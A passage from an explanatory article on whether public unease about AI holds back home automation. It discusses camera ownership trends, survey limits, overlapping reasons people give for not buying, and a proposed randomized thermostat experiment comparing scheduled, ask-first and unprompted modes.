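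Similarly, camera ownership has grown despite public suspicion of AI. In Pew's survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected the opposite. Over the year to the end of 2025, ownership of video doorbells in American internet households rose by seven percentage points and of smart cameras by six, while ownership of any core device rose by four. Cameras watch and send alerts but rarely change anything in the house, so people who want software to inform them but not to act could buy one without contradiction.

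### Why the figures can't isolate unease

Surveys of owners leave out the people who were most uneasy, and people who have never lived with automation can only guess how they would feel about it. When a survey covers both groups, as Copeland's does, owners differ from non-owners in income, interest in gadgets and experience as well as in trust.

A purchase also doesn't show which features the buyer accepted. Two neighbours may have the same thermostat, and both count as owners even if one has its learning turned on and the other only uses it to change the temperature from bed. Similarly, the lack of a purchase doesn't show why someone held back.

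The stated reasons also overlap. People who say "I don't need it" may be politely refusing something they find unsettling, and those who cite privacy may be reluctant to spend the money but want a more respectable reason. Even automation that requires no trust leaves people dissatisfied, since Californian households that had set their own thermostat schedules overrode them nearly twice a day.

A manufacturer could separate these reasons with an experiment. It would sell one thermostat at one price and randomly set each unit to follow a schedule, ask before changing the temperature, or change it unprompted. It would then compare how many customers in each group returned the thermostat or turned the feature off. Amazon would need less preparation because Hunches already has a version that asks first and one that acts unprompted.
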